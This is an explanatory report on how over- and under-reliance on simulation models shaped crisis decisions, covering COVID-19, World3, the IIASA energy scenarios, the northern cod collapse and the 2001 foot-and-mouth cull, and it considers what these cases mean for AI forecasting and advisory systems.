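# What the history of model-guided crisis policy teaches about relying on AI advisory systems

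## What crisis models and AI advisers do, and what it means to rely on them too much

A simulation model is a set of equations or rules that a computer uses to calculate what would follow from stated assumptions. Governments use such models when they face a danger they cannot rehearse, such as a new epidemic, an energy shortage, a collapsing fish stock or a warming climate. The output seldom determines policy alone, but it influences how large officials think the danger is and which responses they consider. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does some of the same work. Weather centres run AI forecasting systems trained on past weather, and other AI systems can write the analysis an official reads or carry out parts of a response. Officials have trusted the older models too much in some crises and too little in others. That history is relevant to how they should treat AI systems, though some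 of the old remedies may not work for the new systems.

### From assumptions to a decision

Britain's response to COVID-19 is a useful example of how a model reaches a minister because several of the people involved have described it. A minister may want to know whether schools can reopen, but a model can only estimate something narrower, such as how many more infections would follow if pupils of certain ages went back. *Modelling that shaped the early COVID-19 pandemic response in the UK* (Brooks-Pollock, Danon and colleagues, 2021) describes the civil servants who turned policymakers' questions into ones that SPI-M-O, the government's committee of epidemic modellers, could work on, and then put the results into language policymakers could use.

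Modellers then put in measured data, such as hospital admissions or surveys of how many people a person meets in a day, and assumptions, such as educated guesses about how people would behave under new rules. At least two groups usually worked on each question independently, and the committee argued over their results and agreed a written statement. That statement went to a broader scientific body, SAGE, which considered it alongside evidence from virology, clinical medicine and the study of behaviour. After that, according to *Challenges on the interaction of models and policy for pandemic control* by Hadley, Challenor and colleagues, "advisers advise and ministers decide".

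In *A consensus of evidence*, Medley (2022), the chair of SPI-M-O, distinguishes evidence from advice. A model can estimate how many infections a closure would prevent, but people disagree about how many jobs, or how much freedom, a prevented infection is worth, and a model cannot settle that disagreement. Medley also describes a constant temptation to show ministers less of the uncertainty so that the decision looks easier.

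The decision then changes the events that the modellers were studying. A rain forecast doesn't affect the rain, but a projection that leads a government to close workplaces alters the epidemic. Modellers therefore have to assume something about future policy before they can run the model, and Medley writes that until about January 2021 British modellers often had to guess what the government intended. Each decision also constrains the next one. Brooks-Pollock and colleagues use the example of a break in social distancing over Christmas. In their simple model, infections grow or shrink at a rate proportional to R − 1, where R is the number of people one infected person infects. R might be 2 without distancing and was about 0.8 under lockdown, so R − 1 goes from +1 to −0.2, and one day of relaxation takes five days of lockdown to undo.

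### One infection, sixty days later

R is a parameter, a number fed into a model. Small uncertainties in a parameter can matter a great deal, as a simple calculation can show.

Suppose one infected person arrives in a city where nobody is immune, and an average of 6.5 days passes between one infection and the next. In 60 days there are 60 ÷ 6.5, or about 9.2, generations of infection. If each person infects R others, the latest generation contains roughly R to the power of 9.2 new cases, which is about 600 for R = 2.0 and about 6,800 for R = 2.6. Raising R by 30 per cent increases the result about elevenfold because the difference compounds with every generation. These values are plausible, since *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) also used 6.5 days, took R = 2.4 as its baseline and examined values from 2.0 to 2.6.

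More detailed calculations show a similar spread. In *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice*, Brouwer, Eisenberg and colleagues (2025) started from a single infected person and sampled 10,000 combinations of parameters plausible for COVID-19 in Michigan. They projected 4,100 reported cases a day after six weeks, with a 95 per cent interval from 1,500 to 15,100.

Sensitivity analysis means varying the inputs in this way to see which ones change the answer and by how much. With R at 2.4 and a gap of 6.5 days between infections, the back-of-the-envelope calculation gives about 3,200 new cases. Shortening the gap to 5.5 days while keeping R the same raises the answer to about 14,000. A team with time to measure only one input more accurately would learn that the gap deserves as much attention as R.

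An official usually wants to know whether the uncertainty would change the choice. Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, treat this as a separate exercise, in which modellers check whether the ranking of the options changes as an uncertain input varies. The ranking may stay the same, so a model that predicts case numbers very poorly can still help an official choose between two measures. For example, the relative effectiveness of different policies barely changed across the range of R that Ferguson and colleagues tried.

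Calibration narrows the range of inputs by adjusting a model's parameters until its output matches past data. If cases have been doubling every five days and the gap between infections is 6.5 days, R must be about 2.5. But a gap of 5.5 days and an R of about 2.1 produce the same doubling. Both versions fit the past equally well and give the same forecast for the next sixty days if nothing changes. Yet stopping the epidemic requires cutting transmission by about 59 per cent in the first version and about 53 per cent in the second. Brouwer and colleagues describe a related problem, which is that case counts alone cannot distinguish a large population at risk, where a small share of infections is reported, from a small one where a large share is. A good fit to the past is therefore weak evidence that the model has the causes right.

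Validation is more demanding because it tests the model against data or events that its builders did not use. How much validation is possible depends on the subject. *Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) distinguishes "weather-like" tasks from "climate-like" ones. A weather centre issues a forecast every six hours and within a few years has thousands to compare with what happened. Climate-like tasks, such as predicting the effect of a country leaving the euro or the hottest day of 2099, have no such record, so the case for trusting a model rests largely on expert judgement. Modelling a new epidemic starts close to the climate-like end and becomes more weather-like as data come in over the following weeks. Thompson and Smith judge a model by whether it is adequate for the decision at hand, and they reject the common defence that it was the best one available.

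The envelope sum also shows the difference between a forecast, a projection and a scenario, terms that people often use interchangeably. "There will be 3,200 new cases around day sixty" is a forecast, a statement of what someone expects to happen, and anyone can check it on day sixty. "If each person infects 2.4 others and nobody changes their behaviour, there will be 3,200" is a projection, a statement of what would happen under given conditions. Those conditions make up a scenario, which a modeller may choose without thinking it likely. Suppose the government closes schools on day thirty and only 300 cases appear. The forecast was wrong, but the projection is untested because its conditions never came about. The number of cases there would have been with schools open is a counterfactual, which modellers can estimate but nobody can observe.

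Specialists define "projection" differently. *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, a workshop report, records a narrower definition from Marc Baguelin of Imperial College London, who uses the word only for an extrapolation that assumes present conditions continue. Specialists agree more on how far ahead a forecast can reach. Medley puts the limit at one or two generations of transmission, because people who are already infected largely determine how much illness there will be in the next fortnight, while everything later depends on behaviour that no one can predict accurately. By that standard, a sixty-day figure is a projection, even if it is stated precisely.

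### Too much weight, or too little

Overreliance means giving advice more weight than its reliability on the question at hand warrants, and underreliance means giving it less. The same model can deserve trust on one question and very little on another. Brouwer and colleagues call mechanistic epidemic models, which represent how infection passes between people, "notoriously poor at forecasting" but consider them very good at comparing scenarios. An official who orders hospital beds to match such a model's sixty-day case forecast is overrelying on it. If the forecast turns out wrong and the official then also discards the model's comparison of two policies, that may be underreliance.

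By this definition, a bad outcome proves neither overreliance nor underreliance. Suppose an adviser is right on eight in ten questions of a certain type, the official alone would be right on six, and nothing identifies the two bad answers in advance. The official should follow the advice every time, and will go wrong twice in ten. Much research on AI advice instead uses the definitions given in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), under which accepting any incorrect recommendation is overreliance and rejecting any correct one is underreliance. By those definitions, the official would have overrelied twice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to this and use as their standard how often a rational decision-maker with the same information would follow the advice. Medley similarly argues that a minister's best available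 decision at the time can turn out badly, while one that ignores the evidence can turn out well.

Evidence of overreliance has to come from what people could have known when they decided. Sridhar (2020), in *Modelling the pandemic*, provides such evidence from the first months of COVID-19. Some early models left out mass testing and tracing, as well as staff shortages, which anyone could have learned by asking. According to Sridhar, governments looking for quick answers still treated projections as certain and lost sight of other sources, such as the experience of other countries. This criticism would hold even if the projections had turned out to be correct.

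### Three kinds of AI system

AI enters the path from model to decision at different points, and what people can check differs from one point to the next.

Forecasting models trained on data replace the simulation itself. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body, put one into regular service on 25 February 2025, alongside its traditional physics-based model. According to ECMWF, the system learned statistical patterns from a reconstruction of the world's weather that goes back to 1979. It has no hand-written equations of motion for the air. ECMWF (2025) reported that it beat leading physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20 per cent, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast.

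A learned model is harder to challenge in detail than a simulation. In an epidemic simulation, a critic can find the line that sets how much people cut their contacts, call it too optimistic, change it and run the model again. Large simulations have hundreds of such inputs, and outsiders do not always read them, but they can. GraphCast, a leading learned weather model, has 36.7 million parameters whose values were set by training, and none of them has a physical name. Researchers are trying to work out what some of the model's internal features represent. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports features that correspond to recognisable physical patterns, along with spurious ones tied to the model's own grid and often unrelated to the weather. *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* (2026) cautions that adjusting a feature with a physical label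 may improve a forecast even if the feature does not work as the process its label names. In weather forecasting, daily scoring makes up for much of this, because people can check a learned model's accuracy without understanding how it works.

Language models do work that human advisers would otherwise do. They learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and developers then train them further to follow instructions. Given a question and a pile of reports, such a system can summarise a simulation's output, compare options and recommend one. Its answer need not be based on a defined list of inputs. If an official asks why it favours closing schools, the system will give reasons that may be good, but they are also generated text and may not match the computation that produced the recommendation. The system can also write and run a simulation. Critics can then inspect the code,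 but not the process that led the system to that simulation rather than another. Recommendations are also harder to score than forecasts. Anyone can check a temperature forecast the next day, but nobody can check a recommendation to evacuate a town in the same way, because nobody sees what would have happened if people had stayed.

Both of these are AI advisers, because a person still receives their output and decides what to do. An orchestrating agent also carries out or coordinates steps of the response. In a flood, it might read the river gauges, choose which districts to alert, send the alerts and assign the pumps. A mistake in a simulation does no harm until somebody acts on it, but an agent may already have sent a pump to the wrong town by the time anyone sees its mistake. Officials therefore have to do most of their weighing beforehand, when they settle what the agent may do without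 asking. If they allow it too much, they have overrelied on it before it makes any particular recommendation.

People who worked with the older models tried several safeguards. They tested models independently, published code and documentation, ran separate models side by side, scored them against events, and left decisions to officials who could overrule the output or stop using it. Some of these safeguards may have worked better than others for simulation models, and some may be better suited to AI than others. Critics can challenge a published equation far more easily than 36.7 million published learned numbers. Scoring a model does not require knowing how it works inside, but it does require many comparable events, and there are few comparable crises.

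## How assumptions and misleading data decided resource forecasts

Natural resources provide some of the oldest cases in which a simulation model shaped how people saw a danger, so critics have had time to obtain the inputs, repeat the calculations and compare the results with events. In World3, a model of the whole world, and in a large energy study of 1981, assumptions largely determined the results. In the Newfoundland cod fishery, scientists had years of measurements, some of which misled them.

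### World3 and *The Limits to Growth*

In 1972 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *The Limits to Growth*, a bestseller about whether economic growth could continue on a finite planet. The team used World3, a model that simulates the world from 1900 to 2100. The Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021) lists population, industrial output, food, services, nonrenewable resources and pollution among the model's main variables. World3 grew out of earlier work by Jay Forrester, the MIT professor who founded system dynamics.

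System dynamics describes the world in stocks and flows. A stock is a quantity that builds up or runs down, such as the number of people or factories, and flows such as births and deaths change it. A feedback loop arises when a stock affects its own flows. Factories produce the equipment for new factories, for example, so industry grows faster as it gets larger. Other loops in World3 work against growth. As the richest mines run out, industry must put more of its capital into extracting each tonne, which leaves less for replacing worn-out machines. Once machines wear out faster than industry replaces them, industrial output shrinks. Farming depends on industry for fertiliser and equipment, so food output falls too, and death rates rise.

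In the standard run, which carried historical patterns forward, this sequence caused industry and then population to decline before 2100. The team then doubled the model's supply of resources. Growth lasted longer, but pollution eventually cut food production and the decline followed. Only runs in which people also limited births and investment ended in a steady state.

Doubling the resources made so little difference because demand grew exponentially. A mineral that would last 250 years at the present rate of use lasts about 61 years if use grows by 4 per cent a year, and a deposit twice the size lasts about 78. Anyone who assumes exponential demand and a fixed supply will find a crisis within a few generations, whatever the size of the supply. The key assumption is that supply is fixed, and it is wrong if scarcity leads people to find substitutes and better methods fast enough to keep up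 with demand.

The economist William Nordhaus made this objection in a 1973 article on *World Dynamics*, Forrester's book about the model that preceded World3. The article was subtitled "Measurement without Data". Nordhaus complained that Forrester had based none of the model's relationships on data or empirical studies, and had allowed too little for technical progress and substitution. Forrester and two colleagues replied that Nordhaus had compared single relationships in the model with data that reflected many influences at once. This may answer some of Nordhaus's comparisons, but it does not provide the missing evidence on how fast substitution happens.

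Many readers took the book for a set of predictions tied to specific dates. In one of its tables, known petroleum reserves would last 20 years if use kept growing and nobody found more, or 50 years if reserves turned out to be five times larger. Critics later said that the book had predicted the end of oil by 1992. The team had left the vertical scales off its graphs so that readers would notice the general pattern and ignore the numbers. Headlines such as *MIT predicted the collapse of today's society in 1972* still appeared, and even the Club of Rome, which had commissioned the book, used "forecast" in the title of its 2021 page.

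Later comparisons with events are less conclusive than such headlines suggest. Graham Turner, an Australian researcher, found in 2008 and again in 2012 that the standard run fitted the data best. Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, compared newer data with four scenarios from a 2005 version of World3, and the standard run was no longer among the two closest. One of those two assumed larger resources and ended in a collapse caused by pollution, while the other assumed rapid technical progress and ended in a milder decline. Growth stops in both within roughly a decade of the study, but data up to 2020 could not show which outcome would occur, if either.

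*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel et al., 2023) adjusted World3's parameters to fit the record more closely. The new version still overshot and collapsed, with most peaks somewhat higher and a few years later. The collapse therefore doesn't depend on the original parameter values, but the study didn't test the feedback loops that produce it, because the researchers left them unchanged.

### The IIASA energy scenarios

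After oil prices jumped in 1973, large computer models, such as the one behind the US government's Project Independence, became a common way for governments to forecast where energy would come from. The most ambitious study came from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research centre near Vienna where scientists from East and West worked together. It took seven years and 225 person-years of work, and cost about $6.5 million. The final report, *Energy in a Finite World* (1981), contained a high and a low scenario of world energy supply up to 2030. The study's leaders drew conclusions from these scenarios that they called robust, including one which implied that the world would have to build a nuclear power plant every few days for fifty years.

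The study divided the world into seven regions and used three models for each. The first calculated how much energy people would need. The second, called MESSAGE, found the cheapest way to supply it within limits on mining and construction. The third estimated what that supply would cost the economy. A widely published diagram showed results cycling through the three models until the results were consistent.

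Bill Keepin, who came to IIASA in 1981 to study the models, tried to find out what this machinery contributed. As Keepin (1983) explains in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios*, he took the study's energy demand as given and worked out the supply with a hand calculator. For oil in the region made up mainly of western Europe, Japan and Australia, he used the cheapest category first, at the maximum rate the inputs allowed, and moved to the next category when it ran out. For electricity he ranked the sources by their assumed cost per kilowatt-year:

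| Source | Assumed cost (1975 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Hydroelectric | 85 |
| Conventional nuclear reactor | 136 |
| Fast breeder reactor | 143 |
| Coal | 152–154 |

He took as much of each source as the construction limits allowed and stopped when he had met demand. His curves for oil, gas and coal matched the published scenarios almost exactly. His electricity mix matched them until at least 2010 and diverged only slightly afterwards.

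The models added very little to the supply figures. An analyst who set a limit on coal mining got that limit back as the coal forecast. The documentation described some of these limits as "guesstimates". The models also had less feedback between them than the diagram suggested, because the economic model's results never returned to the start of the loop.

Keepin then looked at how far the nuclear result depended on small cost differences. The fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses, initially cost $7 more than a conventional reactor. In the model, the region ran out of cheap uranium in 2005, which raised the cost of conventional nuclear power from $136 to $146 and made the breeder $3, or about 2 per cent, cheaper. MESSAGE always selected the cheapest option, so it added breeders as fast as the limits allowed. In the low scenario for Latin America, raising the share of uranium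 counted as cheap from 1.6 to 8.7 per cent removed all breeders.

In the low scenario for the United States and Canada, Keepin raised nuclear costs by 16 per cent and the coal limit by what he described as 7 per cent. Nuclear power's share of electricity in 2030 fell from 77 per cent to zero, and coal's rose from 8 to 85 per cent. Costs could easily change that much, since by 1982 the real cost of nuclear and coal electricity had already risen to more than double the study's figures. The published sensitivity analysis did not reveal this problem because it doubled the cost of every kind of electricity at once, which left their ranking by cost unchanged. IIASA researchers had found in 1975, using an earlier version of the model, that changing costs could move a technology's share from zero to over 70 per cent, but the final report did not mention this finding.

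Keepin published the work in 1984 as *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios*, and in the same year he and the sociologist Brian Wynne brought the criticism to a wider audience in the journal *Nature*. Wolf Häfele, who had led the energy study, and his colleague Hans-Holger Rogner answered the 1983 paper in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios? A Rebuttal* (1984). They wrote that Keepin had misunderstood what the models were for. They had used them to keep many figures consistent across seven regions and had never meant to forecast. They said the calculation was easy once the inputs were settled, because "there is nothing easier than a solved problem." The hard work had gone into the inputs, such as asking coal experts how much western Europe could mine and working out how much coal ships and harbours could handle.

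Häfele and Rogner also found a weakness in the North American test. The 7 per cent referred to cumulative coal use over fifty years, but by 2030 Keepin had raised the annual limit by almost 40 per cent. When Häfele and Rogner reran MESSAGE with a 7 per cent increase, nuclear power survived, but its output in 2030 still fell by about two-thirds, from 491 to 160 gigawatt-years. Their correction therefore confirms that the result was fragile. They acknowledged that models of this type switch from one option to another on the slightest advantage. Their case for the breeder rested on a separate argument, that uranium for conventional reactors would run short after about 2020 or 2030. That argument may have been reasonable in 1981, but it means that the evidence for breeders was the uranium estimate and that the computer runs added no independent support.

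The team had not avoided forecasting entirely. Schrattenholzer (1993), a member of the original group, reports in *The IIASA Scenarios of 1981 Compared with the IEW Results of 1992* that the designers thought there was a 50 per cent chance that real development would fall between the high and low scenarios. The low scenario followed total energy use closely up to 1990, but its nuclear figure for 2020 was at least three times the median of other analysts' 1992 projections. It would have given officials a fairly good rough total but badly misled them about how many reactors to build.

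### Counting northern cod

Northern cod live off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland. Fleets from more than a dozen countries caught about 800,000 tonnes of them in 1968, and the stock then shrank. In 1977 Canada took control of the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast, expelled most foreign boats and set out to rebuild the stock by catching only about a fifth of the fishable cod each year. To set that quota in tonnes, government scientists had to know how many cod there were.

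Nobody can count them directly, so scientists work backwards from the catch. Samplers record how many fish of each age the boats land. A cod caught at age eight must have been alive at seven, six and five, so scientists start with the fish still alive today and add back those that boats caught, along with an allowance for natural deaths. With the usual allowance, which removes about 18 per cent of the fish a year, a standard version of the sum is

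N(a) = N(a + 1) × e^0.2 + C(a) × e^0.1

where N(a) is the number of fish alive at the start of age a, and C(a) is the number that boats catch at that age.

Suppose boats catch 20 million fish from one year's brood at age five, 20 million at six, 15 million at seven and 10 million at eight. If 10 million are still alive after that, there must have been about 116 million at age five; if 30 million are alive, about 161 million. Tripling the guess about the survivors raises the estimate for age five by only 38 per cent. The method is therefore fairly reliable for past stocks but weakest for the current stock, on which a quota depends. An overestimate of the current stock becomes apparent only some years later, when the expected fish do not appear in the catch.

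Scientists therefore needed another way to tell how many cod were alive now. They had autumn surveys, in which research vessels towed nets through the area, and commercial trawlers' reports of how much they caught per hour of fishing. The catch rate can stay high while a stock collapses. If cod are spread evenly over 100 squares of sea, three-quarters of them die, and the survivors gather in 25 squares at the old density, trawlers fishing in those squares will catch as much per hour as before. A survey that samples all 100 squares will find a quarter as many fish. Newfoundland's offshore fleet did fish mainly on the dense groups that cod form around spawning time. Captains were also getting better at catching fish, which can keep the catch rate up as the stock falls. Any stand-in measure can stop tracking the quantity it stands for, as web searches for flu symptoms later did in Google Flu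 Trends.

*Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels* (Baird, Bishop and Murphy, 1991) is the government scientists' own account of what happened. The research surveys always indicated fewer cod than the trawlers' catch rates did. The scientists usually chose a figure midway between the two estimates because they had no justification for giving either more weight.

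### The warnings and the closure

People who fished from small boats near the shore noticed early that their catches were falling, and they blamed the trawlers offshore. Their association paid three biologists at Memorial University of Newfoundland to review the official figures. According to *The Role of Weak Fisheries Science in the Northern Cod Stock Collapse*, a master's report from the same university, the biologists concluded in 1986 that boats had taken 30 to 50 per cent of the fishable cod stock each year since 1977, instead of the intended 20 per cent. Officials at the Department of Fisheries and Oceans dismissed the review as superficial.

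George Winters, a scientist inside the department, had reached a similar view. *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?* (Hutchings, Walters and Haedrich, 1997) describes a paper he presented to the department's advisory committee in November 1986. Winters argued that his colleagues had overestimated the stock since 1977 because they relied too much on trawler catch rates, and that heavy offshore fishing explained the poor catches near the coast. The committee accepted that its past estimates had been too high. It should have advised catches 30 to 70 per cent lower than those it recommended. Even so, it described the uncertainty as no worse than for other cod stocks.

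Then the autumn survey of 1986 found far more cod than any before it. The result nearly matched the trawlers' data, and the scientists had a plausible reason to trust it. The water had been unusually cold in 1984 and 1985, and surveys had also found fewer flatfish, though few boats were catching them, so the low cod counts of those years might have been wrong. In 1987 the scientists estimated the stock at about 1.5 million tonnes. Hutchings and colleagues object that cod could not have multiplied so fast in a single year. The scientists could have known this at the time, so they relied too heavily on the figure.

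The quota for 1988 was 266,000 tonnes. By early 1989 two more surveys had shown that the 1986 result was a fluke, and scientists soon cut their estimate of the 1986 stock by about 40 per cent, to roughly 900,000 tonnes. Under the rule of catching a fifth of the fish, the 1989 quota would now have been 125,000 tonnes. The minister set it at 235,000, which the scientists expected to keep the stock roughly stable. For 1991 the advisory committee calculated that the same rule implied 100,000 tonnes, but advised that fishing need not be cut that far. A panel of industry and government representatives then discussed only options from 150,000 to 200,000 tonnes, and the minister chose 190,000.

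Canada closed the northern cod fishery on 2 July 1992. Hutchings and colleagues estimate that the mass of spawning fish had by then fallen nearly a hundredfold from its historical level. About 30,000 people lost their jobs, according to Goodlede's *As Northern cod stocks rebound, Newfoundlanders are expressing cautious optimism*, a summary of press reporting. The government said the closure would last two years, based on a projection that spawning cod would increase more than sixfold by 1994. That required the stock to grow by 126 to 200 per cent a year, but published estimates of how fast it could grow ranged from 9 to 19 per cent. At those rates, a sixfold increase would take between ten and twenty-one years.

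### What caused the collapse

Scientists still disagree about how much the trawlers' catch rates contributed to the overestimates. Baird and colleagues list them first among the causes. The rates more than tripled between 1978 and 1985, partly because the fleet had become more efficient, and the scientists who made the estimates gave them too much weight. Fisheries textbooks and courses have often used this case to teach that commercial catch rates are a dangerous guide to abundance and that governments need independent surveys whatever estimation method they use.

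Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, tested that lesson by re-estimating the historical stock from research surveys alone. Using catch rates had inflated the estimates in some years, but Shelton found no evidence that the scientists' assumption about how catch rates relate to stock size contributed significantly to the collapse.

The sequence of events partly supports Shelton's doubts. The most damaging number, the 1986 count, came from a research survey, which was supposed to be the safer source. From 1989 the minister had a much lower estimate and still allowed almost twice the catch that the department's own rule implied. Catch rates probably mattered most before 1986, when they made the surveys' warnings easier to discount, but they cannot explain the quotas for 1989 and 1991.

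Hutchings and colleagues put more of the blame on the department, which they accuse of presenting a single official consensus, hiding disagreement among its scientists and keeping survey data from anyone outside the yearly assessments. Their evidence is uneven. The treatment of the 1986 warnings fits the accusation well, since the department publicly rejected a review whose main conclusion its own committee shared. They also describe the reprimand of a scientist who told a newspaper that overfishing had destroyed the stocks, but it dates from 1995, too late to have contributed to the collapse. Officials may have filtered the science behind the 1991 quota, but the advisory scientists had already softened it by saying that the lowest option was unnecessary.

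### The stock today

The fishery's long closure formally ended in 2024. In June 2026, the Government of Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) announced that the stock was in the "healthy zone" for the first time since 1992 and raised the commercial quota from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes. The main fishers' union had welcomed the assessment behind the increase. Oceans North (2026), a conservation group, said it remained concerned about the stock's long-term sustainability. Critics quoted by ILR Today put total removals at more than 65,000 tonnes, including recreational and foreign catches, and argue that the department has made the recovery look better by changing the benchmarks for a healthy stock.

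The department's scientists now use more kinds of evidence and state their uncertainty. According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025), their model also uses data from tagged fish, inshore surveys and the abundance of capelin, a small fish that cod eat. Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2026) estimates a 21 per cent chance that the stock will decline by 2029 with no catch, and a 53 per cent chance with removals of 85,734 tonnes a year. A minister can still choose a high quota, but has to do so knowing those odds.

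In 1987 officials had a single figure of 1.5 million tonnes, based on two series of nine yearly values each that had disagreed until the last survey. The IIASA scenarios contained many pages of regional detail but used one cost estimate per technology for fifty years. World3's smooth curves covered two centuries but were based on relationships that nobody had tested separately. In all three cases the precision came from the calculation and hid how little independent evidence supported the answer.

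## How models drove urgent decisions in two epidemics

As the northern cod declined over decades, scientists could revise their estimates every year. Infections in an epidemic can double within days, so officials may have to act on a model that nobody has had time to test. British officials did so in 2001, when foot-and-mouth disease spread among livestock, and again in 2020 with COVID-19. Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London worked on an influential model in both epidemics.

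### Foot-and-mouth disease and the three models

Foot-and-mouth is a fast-spreading viral disease of cattle, sheep and pigs. Countries that have it lose much of their export trade in meat and animals. A laboratory confirmed the first British case on 20 February 2001. By then at least 57 farms had the virus, according to the National Audit Office's *The 2001 Outbreak of Foot and Mouth Disease* (2002). Sheep had carried most of it, and vets find the disease hard to recognise in sheep.

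The Ministry of Agriculture followed its existing plan. It banned livestock movements, killed the animals on infected farms and looked for "dangerous contacts", meaning other farms whose animals might have been exposed to the virus. The plan allowed for no more than ten infected farms at a time, and vets soon fell behind. The Lessons to be Learned Inquiry's *Foot and Mouth Disease 2001 Inquiry Report* found that in the first four weeks vets killed the animals within 24 hours of the farmer's report at only one infected farm in ten. On 11 March the minister said on television that he was "absolutely certain" the disease was under control. The next day his scientists, using computer models, tentatively estimated that 1,000 to 2,000 farms would eventually be infected, and the final count was 2,026.

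Three models informed the decisions that followed. Ferguson and his colleagues at Imperial wrote equations for how the number of infected farms would change, accounting for contacts between farms having become more local since the movement ban. Researchers at Cambridge and Edinburgh simulated every farm separately. The third model, InterSpread, came from Massey University in New Zealand, and the ministry's epidemiologists used it to simulate several routes of infection, such as animal movements and the wind.

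The Cambridge and Edinburgh model shows most clearly why neighbouring farms became the target. In its simplest form, the rate at which infected farm i infects healthy farm j is

rate = (T₁ × sheep on i + T₂ × cattle on i) × (S₁ × sheep on j + S₂ × cattle on j) × K(d)

Here T₁ and T₂ measure how readily sheep and cattle pass the disease on, and S₁ and S₂ measure how readily they catch it. K(d) falls as the distance d between the farms grows, so a farm next door to an infected one is in more danger than a similar farm ten miles away. The modellers estimated K from infections that vets had traced.

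The modellers supported a rule that vets kill all susceptible animals on an infected farm within 24 hours and on every adjoining farm within 48. A made-up example shows the reasoning behind the 24-hour limit. Suppose a farm is infectious for five days before the farmer reports the disease and three days afterwards, and infects 1.3 other farms in that time. If vets kill the animals one day after the report, the farm is infectious for six days instead of eight and infects just under one other, so the epidemic starts to shrink. Killing animals on adjoining farms was meant to remove those that carried the virus but did not look ill yet. It also left fewer nearby farms for the virus to infect.

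### Who gave the advice

Alex Donaldson ran the Pirbright Laboratory, Britain's centre for research on foot-and-mouth disease, and sat on the Science Group that advised the government's chief scientific adviser, David King. He says in *Lessons to be learned from foot-and-mouth outbreaks* (2016) that four teams of modellers dominated the group. He and his colleague Paul Kitching, its two foot-and-mouth experts from Pirbright, only listened for long periods. The ministry's chief scientist said that a formally constituted committee "would have looked very different".

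The two experts accepted the 24-hour rule because it had worked in earlier outbreaks in Britain and Denmark, but they strongly opposed the 48-hour rule. The Imperial team had ignored which species each farm kept, although species differ greatly in how much virus they give off and how much it takes to infect them. The team had also assumed that a whole herd became infected at once and gave off virus at the maximum rate until slaughter.

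If Donaldson's dates are right, King announced the rule on 23 March, three days before the group's regular meetings began. The Independent reported that Iain Anderson, who led the official inquiry, could not find out who had decided to extend the cull. Ministers did not follow all of the group's recommendations. Its members unanimously favoured vaccinating 200,000 cattle in Cumbria, but the government dropped the idea after the farmers' union and the food industry resisted.

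### Whether the cull on adjoining farms worked

Kitching became one of the best-known critics. *Use and abuse of mathematical models* (Kitching, Thrusfield and Taylor, 2006) blames "unvalidated predictive models" for the extra culling and accuses the modellers of scientific opportunism. *Destructive tension* (Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues, 2011) calculates that the movement ban and the traditional killing of infected herds had brought the spread under control seven days before the adjoining-farm cull began. It also criticises the modellers for using data from dissimilar epidemics and inaccurate livestock population figures.

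The modellers reply that the epidemic would have been larger and longer without the cull. Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues (2009) tested this in *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease*, using a later version of the Cambridge and Edinburgh model. They counted every farm that lost its livestock to disease control, infected or not. In the table, "prompt" means that vets met the 24-hour and 48-hour targets, which they rarely did in 2001.

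| Policy | Farms losing livestock | Length in days |
|---|---|---|
| What happened in 2001 | 10,598 | 220 |
| Simulated: no adjoining-farm cull | 13,145 | 346 |
| Simulated: all adjoining farms | 9,223 | 195 |
| Simulated: prompt, no adjoining-farm cull | 11,894 | 314 |
| Simulated: prompt, all adjoining farms | 7,468 | 181 |

These results are compatible with an early peak. Suppose 100 farms are infected and each infects 0.9 others on average. The epidemic is already shrinking, but it will still reach another 900 farms before it dies out. If a cull lowers that average to 0.8, the epidemic will reach only another 400. A cull that starts after the peak can therefore do a lot of good, provided it doesn't kill the animals on more farms than it saves. It can help even when few of the culled farms were infected, because it leaves fewer farms for the virus to infect. At a Foundation for Science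 and Technology (2002) debate, one speaker had treated the low share of positive tests as evidence of overkill.

Tildesley and colleagues' figures are less decisive than the averages suggest. Without the cull, 95 per cent of their simulated epidemics fell between 9,499 and 16,188 farms, a range that includes the real total of 10,598. The evidence that the cull shortened the epidemic is a little stronger, because the real epidemic lasted 220 days, just below the simulated range of 229 to 529 days without the cull. The researchers also estimated the model's parameters from the 2001 epidemic, so the simulations are not an independent test. *The performance of approximations of farm contiguity* notes that the original model matched the regional pattern well, but that simulations identified only about 12 per cent of the farms that reported cases, partly because chance plays a large role in which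 farms are infected.

The University of Warwick's *Foot and Mouth Disease*, a page by modellers who worked on the epidemic, gives a more dramatic figure, estimating that more than three times as many farms would have been affected if vets had culled only on infected farms. That scenario also leaves out the cull of dangerous contacts, which almost nobody disputed, so the figure isn't evidence for the 48-hour rule. The page calls the way the team fitted its parameters in 2001 "somewhat ad-hoc".

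Whether officials relied too much on the models depends on what they could have known on 23 March. Infection had just peaked, but they could not have known that, because animals take days to fall ill, farmers take time to notice, and the inquiry found that the ministry's systems for collecting information barely worked for at least three weeks that month. They could have known that the models were untested and that the two foot-and-mouth experts in the group thought the way the models handled different species was badly wrong. They relied on the models more than was justified at the time when they went ahead with a uniform rule for every adjoining farm, even if the rule did some good. From 26 April the government allowed some cattle and rare breeds to be spared, and vets could also use some discretion about adjoining farms.

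### Six million animals or ten

Published totals for the animals killed range from about six million to ten million. The government's figure, in Hansard's *HL Deb 06 February 2002 vol 631 c94WA* (2002), was about 6.5 million. About 4 million of these were killed to control the disease, and 2.5 million were killed under schemes for animals that farmers could no longer move or sell. Kitching and colleagues put the total at about ten million.

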